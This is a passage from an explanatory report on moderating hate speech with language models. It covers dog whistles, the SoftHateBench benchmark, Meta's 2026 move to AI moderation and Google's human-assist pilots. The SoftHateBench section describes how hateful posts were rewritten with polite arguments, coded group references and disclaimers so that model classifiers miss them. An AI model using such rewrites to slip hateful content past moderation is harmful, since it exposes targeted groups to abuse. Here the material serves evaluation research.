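### Phrases with a second meaning

Restoring text to plain language helps little with dog whistles, which are already in plain language. The moderator has to decide which of the phrase's two meanings the writer intended. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used language models for this in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* and collected 16,550 examples in which the coded meaning was the likely one. They trace dog whistles to United States politics and note that social media users have since adopted them to evade hate speech detection while keeping plausible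 deniability.

A model can choose between two meanings only after someone has noticed the second one. It can then look for signs of that meaning in the rest of the post, such as the subject or the writer's other phrases. For the invented "early birds", an operator could add the clan's meaning to the policy prompt, but a rule banning the phrase would also catch players who use it to mean people who get up early.

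The deniability also makes the labels less reliable. An outsider will probably label the comment about early birds harmless, and a model that flags it will then be scored as wrong. A test of dog whistles therefore needs annotators who know the code, much as the tests of reclaimed slurs needed people from the targeted groups. Even these annotators can't always tell whether a particular writer knows the code.

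### Hostility in polite language

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests hostility that is implied by an argument. The dataset was built from 4,745 openly or indirectly hateful posts in existing datasets. For each post, DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the hostile conclusion and worked backwards to two statements that could support it, a widely shared value and a claim about a particular group. In one example, the value is that groups which increase crime harm the community, and the claim is that a particular group has increased crime in the town. The accusation that this group harms the community and the conclusion that the town should expel it are left unstated.

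Su and colleagues then made each argument harder to detect in two ways. In one version, they replaced the group's name with a vaguer or coded reference. In the other, they rewrote the argument as a social media post with disclaimers and no named group. The general-purpose models could answer only "hateful" or "safe", with no explanation. For some of the twelve systems, the table shows the percentage of posts each one caught. The last row shows the percentage of posts in a sample of 500 in which a majority of human annotators could find the hostile view.

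| System | Hateful original | Polite argument | Vague or coded group | Disclaimers, no named group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
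| Human annotators | not tested | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

Detection rates fall steeply from the original posts to the polite versions, but the rates for the originals are inflated for some systems. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if most of eleven detectors flagged it, and they later tested several of those detectors. They also discarded polite versions that two other hate speech classifiers flagged. The selection therefore favoured originals that are easy to detect and polite versions that are hard to detect.

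The human results also lower the score we should expect from a good moderator. In the last column, annotators couldn't find a hostile view in 36% of the sampled posts, so letting those through may be the right decision. One published example was originally a threat to burn a Muslim woman's headscarf. The polite version says that public institutions often ban clothing seen as promoting a religious ideology, and that several have rejected headscarves. A reader who hadn't seen the original could take it for news reporting.

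To find out why models missed these posts, Su and colleagues gave three small models the unstated accusation along with the text. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the posts with disclaimers rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models can recognise the hostility but fail to reconstruct the steps that lead to it.

This is a kind of deciphering step, but the researchers did the deciphering by stating outright in the prompt that a group harms the community. That left the model little to infer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find the accusation itself. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b caught only 10.7% of the posts with disclaimers, so being allowed to reason evidently isn't enough for every model.

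A prompt that told a model to look for a hidden accusation could also make it flag harmless posts. The main experiment can't measure this risk because all its posts count as hateful, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. Qwen3Guard's score rose from 27.7% to 70.8% when the group's name became vaguer, which might reflect skill at recognising coded references or a habit of flagging vague wording.

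Su and colleagues also built a smaller set that included harmless arguments, on which GPT-5 mini was right 72.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3%. They made the harmless arguments by reversing the conclusion, so that a post might imply that a group deserves protection. Such a post is easier to tell from hate than an ordinary argument for stricter border controls, and false alarms on arguments like that one would do the most damage to political debate.

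### Innocent uses and new codes

The Oversight Board looked at the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that had drawn the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. Most were animal videos, memes and pranks. In discussions about Black people, some posts used the emoji as an insult, while others described or condemned racism. Some users who appeared to be Black used it jokingly about themselves, although the Board couldn't verify who they were. A rule that removed the emoji from every discussion of race would silence people reporting abuse.

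Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. This makes misses like the two in the decision more likely. Training a model on more coded examples, as the Board recommends, can increase wrongful removals.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, saw this happen after very little training. They tested nine models on about 20,000 toxic Chinese sentences with eight kinds of disguise, based on the look, sound or meaning of the characters. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on ten disguised examples. Detection rose from below 60% to above 98% on two kinds of disguise, but the false-alarm rate on normal Chinese text rose from 2% to more than 30%. On a forum with 990,000 harmless comments, false alarms would rise from about 20,000 to about 300,000. Native speakers who checked the trained model's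 output found that it still didn't understand the disguised sentences, so it had apparently only learned to flag more text.

Users also change their codes once moderators learn them. These experiments all use fixed collections of text, so they don't show how long a trained model stays useful. Ma and colleagues point out that the pronunciation of Chinese characters is fairly stable, so a table of sound-alikes should last, whereas a list of toxic words needs regular additions. A dog whistle can go out of date as soon as a group adopts another phrase.

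An operator can describe a new code in the policy prompt the day someone reports it, but the model may apply the description too widely, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did with its ten examples. Before using the new wording, the operator can test it on recent posts that contain the same phrase or emoji, including harmless ones, and check whether it causes more false alarms than the old wording. The harmless posts have to come from people who use the expression, since a random sample of the forum may not include any such posts.

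## Meta's 2026 move to moderation by language models

In March 2026 Meta said it would moderate its platforms with AI systems that could keep up with changing slang, code words and emoji. By June, according to press reports, language models had taken over half of the reviews that people used to do. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess.

### From early tests to most reviews

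Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* on 19 March that it would introduce the new systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently outperformed current methods. The company would rely less on outside firms that supply moderators. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to restore a disabled account or report someone to the police. Meta didn't specify the kind of AI in the announcement, but Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that the company had built the tools on large language models.

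Most of the early results were about fraud. In tests, the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They also caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no results for hate speech or harassment, where sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and coded insults cause most of the difficulty. A joke between friends lacks the kind of evidence that often exposes a fake shop, such as a suspicious web address or implausible prices.

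In May Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included platform safety staff, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI agents. Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters as Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of layoffs hours before the first began. These plans covered the whole company, so they don't show how many moderators lost their jobs or how well the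 moderation models work.

The Financial Times reported on Meta's moderation in June. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% of tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a plan covering the vast majority of posts and ads. Its headline overstates the plan, because the 90% refers to tasks, not jobs. The figure for human review requests also excludes the many cases that older classifiers settle before anyone asks for a review.

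Even so, the timetable is much shorter than "the next few years". The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denied this. The sources also said that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The tests of GPT-3.5 on Reddit rules showed that changing the model can change the verdicts even if the policy stays the same. Meta's published results don't compare Gemini with Muse Spark.

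### What Meta and its employees say

The Guardian published the employees' complaints on 25 November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts them and Meta's reply. The table combines that account with Meta's announcement and the June coverage.

| Subject | Meta | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | The systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average | The systems often remove posts they shouldn't |
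| Violations found | 10% more than people find | No figure |
| Nuance | The systems can learn slang, code words and the customs of small subcultures | The systems often miss nuance |
| Languages | The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages | The systems do worse in languages other than English |
| Appeals | Users can still appeal | Mistakes are harder to put right than before |
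| Pace | No system goes live until it consistently beats current methods | The rollout is too fast, with too little oversight |

Some of these claims are compatible. A model can process posts in a language and still judge them badly, and it can make fewer mistakes overall while making more on satire. The employees are unnamed and give no error rates. Staff who deal with complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong, though they can also see failures that an average doesn't show. The employees also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, which could by itself make appeals slower.

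Meta told the Guardian that its percentages came from its "latest tests". But the same two percentages had already appeared in the June coverage, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes them to tests since March. They may therefore be weak evidence of how the systems performed in the autumn, after more of the rollout and perhaps the change of model.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

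Meta's wording suggests that a "mistake" here means acting against a post that broke no rule. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If a model finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes on the same material, it removes 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. Precision rises from 90% to about 92%. If the lower cost leads Meta to review twice as many similar posts, wrongful removals rise to 174, compared with 100 under human review.

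The second percentage has no baseline either. If people caught 50% of violations, 10% more would mean 55%, and if they caught 80%, it would mean 88%.

Moderation can also get worse for some users while the average improves. For example, human moderators might make 100 mistakes, 80 on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. If a model made 60 and 27 on the same posts, the total would fall by 13% to 87, but mistakes in other languages would rise by 35%. Meta hasn't published a breakdown by language, so outsiders can't check whether something like this has happened. Similarly, large gains on scams could outweigh losses on political jokes in the average.

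Before a system goes live, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The company doesn't say how many reviewers judge each post, how often they agree, or whether they know the model's answer beforehand. According to heise online, the models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. A model trained this way can learn the reviewers' errors, and a test against similar reviewers would count those errors as correct. In the monkey emoji cases, for example, reviewers had left both posts up.

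According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people post hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them. Most posts are never at risk of removal, so this percentage can be low even when many removals are wrong. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* lists at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day in total. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. These figures cover all of Meta's enforcement before the March announcement. The 13% can't simply be subtracted from them, because it compares models with human reviewers rather than with the older classifiers.

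Meta tracks missed violations through prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks a rule. The estimate depends on the people who label the samples. Late in 2025, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the change to better training for reviewers. The company says it will now also use AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that measures prevalence resembles the one that moderates content, both may mistake the same coded insult for harmless chat, and the estimate would not count it. Meta hasn't explained how it will guard against this.

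### The Oversight Board and the EFF

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also hoped that models would spare human reviewers some of the most disturbing material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and might not adapt quickly enough in a crisis. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that people could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

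On 1 October the Oversight Board published a call for public evidence, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In it, the Board repeats these hopes and warnings and asks how companies should route posts to human reviewers, audit their models and handle appeals. The Board will use the answers, along with its early access to Meta's new system, to write guidance for the whole industry. That access could make the Board better informed than any other outside body, but it is confidential, so readers may be unable to check some of the evidence behind the Board's conclusions.

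The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group, is more sceptical. It accepts that automation can protect moderators from psychological harm and might become more accurate with time, but regards many of the failures as a predictable result of automating judgements about language and culture. In July 2026 EFF made eight recommendations. Companies should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
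- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data
- let users appeal and supply context, with people deciding the appeals promptly
- assess the effect of their moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside contractors to the same standards

The other two are for lawmakers, who should not require automated moderation, even indirectly, or dictate technical designs to favour or suppress particular speech.

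According to a leaked Meta document that EFF cites as evidence, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. Those algorithms predate the current models, so the figure doesn't indicate how accurate the current models are. But it does show that a system can fail badly in one language while the company reports good results overall.

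### Filtering, escalating and highlighting

Google has tested EFF's first recommendation on a small scale. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) used 40,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had found to violate one of four policies, and 10,000 that they had found harmless. Two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, classified each comment with a single token, "Yes" or "No", and the team used the probability of "Yes" as a score with an adjustable cutoff.

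With the larger model and five similar, already labelled comments in each prompt, accuracy was between 90% and 98%, depending on the policy. Thomas and colleagues didn't think this was good enough for the model to decide alone, and simulated three ways of combining it with people:

1. **Filter out clear cases.** The model removes posts with very low scores from the queue, and people review the rest.
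2. **Escalate clear violations.** The model acts at once on posts with very high scores, or puts them at the front of the queue.
3. **Check the reviewers.** The model and a person both judge a post, and more people look at it if the two disagree.

In the table, the filter had to send 99% of violations to people, and at least 95% of escalated posts had to be real violations. The last two columns come from 400 disagreements between model and reviewer, which researchers on the team judged. The researchers lacked the context to decide the remaining cases.

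| Policy | Harmless comments filtered out | Violations escalated | Reviewer right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75% | 61% | 43% | 49% |
| Violent extremism | 55% | 83% | 50% | 34% |
| Harassment | 71% | 49% | 47% | 43% |
| Election misinformation | 98% | 99.7% | 52% | 43% |

When the model and a reviewer disagreed about hate speech, the researchers sided with the model slightly more often, though they weren't trained reviewers and didn't see the surrounding conversation. Mistaken human labels could also make Meta's models look worse or better than they are.

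The escalation results depend on half the comments being violations. In the live queue Google used for its pilots, only about 10% of posts broke a rule, even though users had reported all of them. If the hate speech model kept its error rates on that mix, its precision on escalated posts would fall from 95% to about 69%. Nearly a third of removals would then be wrong if escalated posts were removed immediately. Moving these posts to the front of a human review queue is therefore much safer than deleting them automatically.

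False alarms matter less in filtering, because they only take up some of a reviewer's time. In one pilot, the model scored 2,700 reported posts over 30 days without affecting any decision. It could have removed 41.5% of them from the queue while passing 95.1% of the violations on to reviewers. That implies about 1,120 fewer reviews and roughly 13 missed violations. It also means the model would have filtered out less than half of the harmless posts, compared with at least 85% in the simulation at a similar recall.

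The pilot's task was harder because its prompt covered more than 20 policies at once. In an earlier test, putting four policies in one prompt had lowered the larger model's accuracy by 2 to 14 points, and accuracy fell most on the last policy. The team therefore made the rules shorter and broader. For instance, a ban on racial stereotypes might become a ban on mentioning anyone's race. This would be a bad rule for removing posts, but it works in a filter because people correct its false alarms.

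In the other pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a rule, and reviewers made every decision. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in the time they took. The pilot compared volunteer reviewers' results over two weeks with highlighting to their results from the two weeks before, so differences in the posts or in the reviewers' experience may explain part of the gain. Thomas and colleagues also warn that highlighting can nudge people into agreeing with the model. It would probably help less with sarcasm or polite insults, where no single word reveals the meaning.

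Meta used a filter of this kind in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Language models removed posts from review queues when they classified them, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. The plan announced in March 2026 goes further, towards what Meta calls "AI-first enforcement", and keeps people for complex or high-impact decisions. How well that works depends partly on which posts reach those people. The Safety-Flag results suggest that using a model's low confidence to select posts would catch some of its errors but miss many. A model that takes a sarcastic comment literally, for example, may label it with high confidence.

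### Appeals and undisclosed details

Appeals are the main safeguard against confident mistakes. Meta says people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. It says users can also appeal the removal of a post, but not whether a person or a model will decide. Thomas and colleagues advise against sending an appeal to the model that made the original decision. A different model might catch some errors, but it would still lack the surrounding context unless users could supply it, as EFF proposes.

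Appeals also show a company where its system fails. If appeals have become harder to make, as the employees say, Meta will learn of fewer mistakes even if its models make as many as before. It will also collect fewer human corrections for training the next version.

Meta hasn't published the prompts its moderation models receive, the thresholds at which they remove a post or refer it to a person, or the content types covered by the nine-in-ten plan. The research by Liu and colleagues shows a prompt that Meta's scientists have experimented with, but Facebook doesn't necessarily use it. Meta also hasn't said whether its models return only a label or write out their reasoning first. If they return only a label, the clearer explanations that the Oversight Board hopes for would have to come from a separate step.
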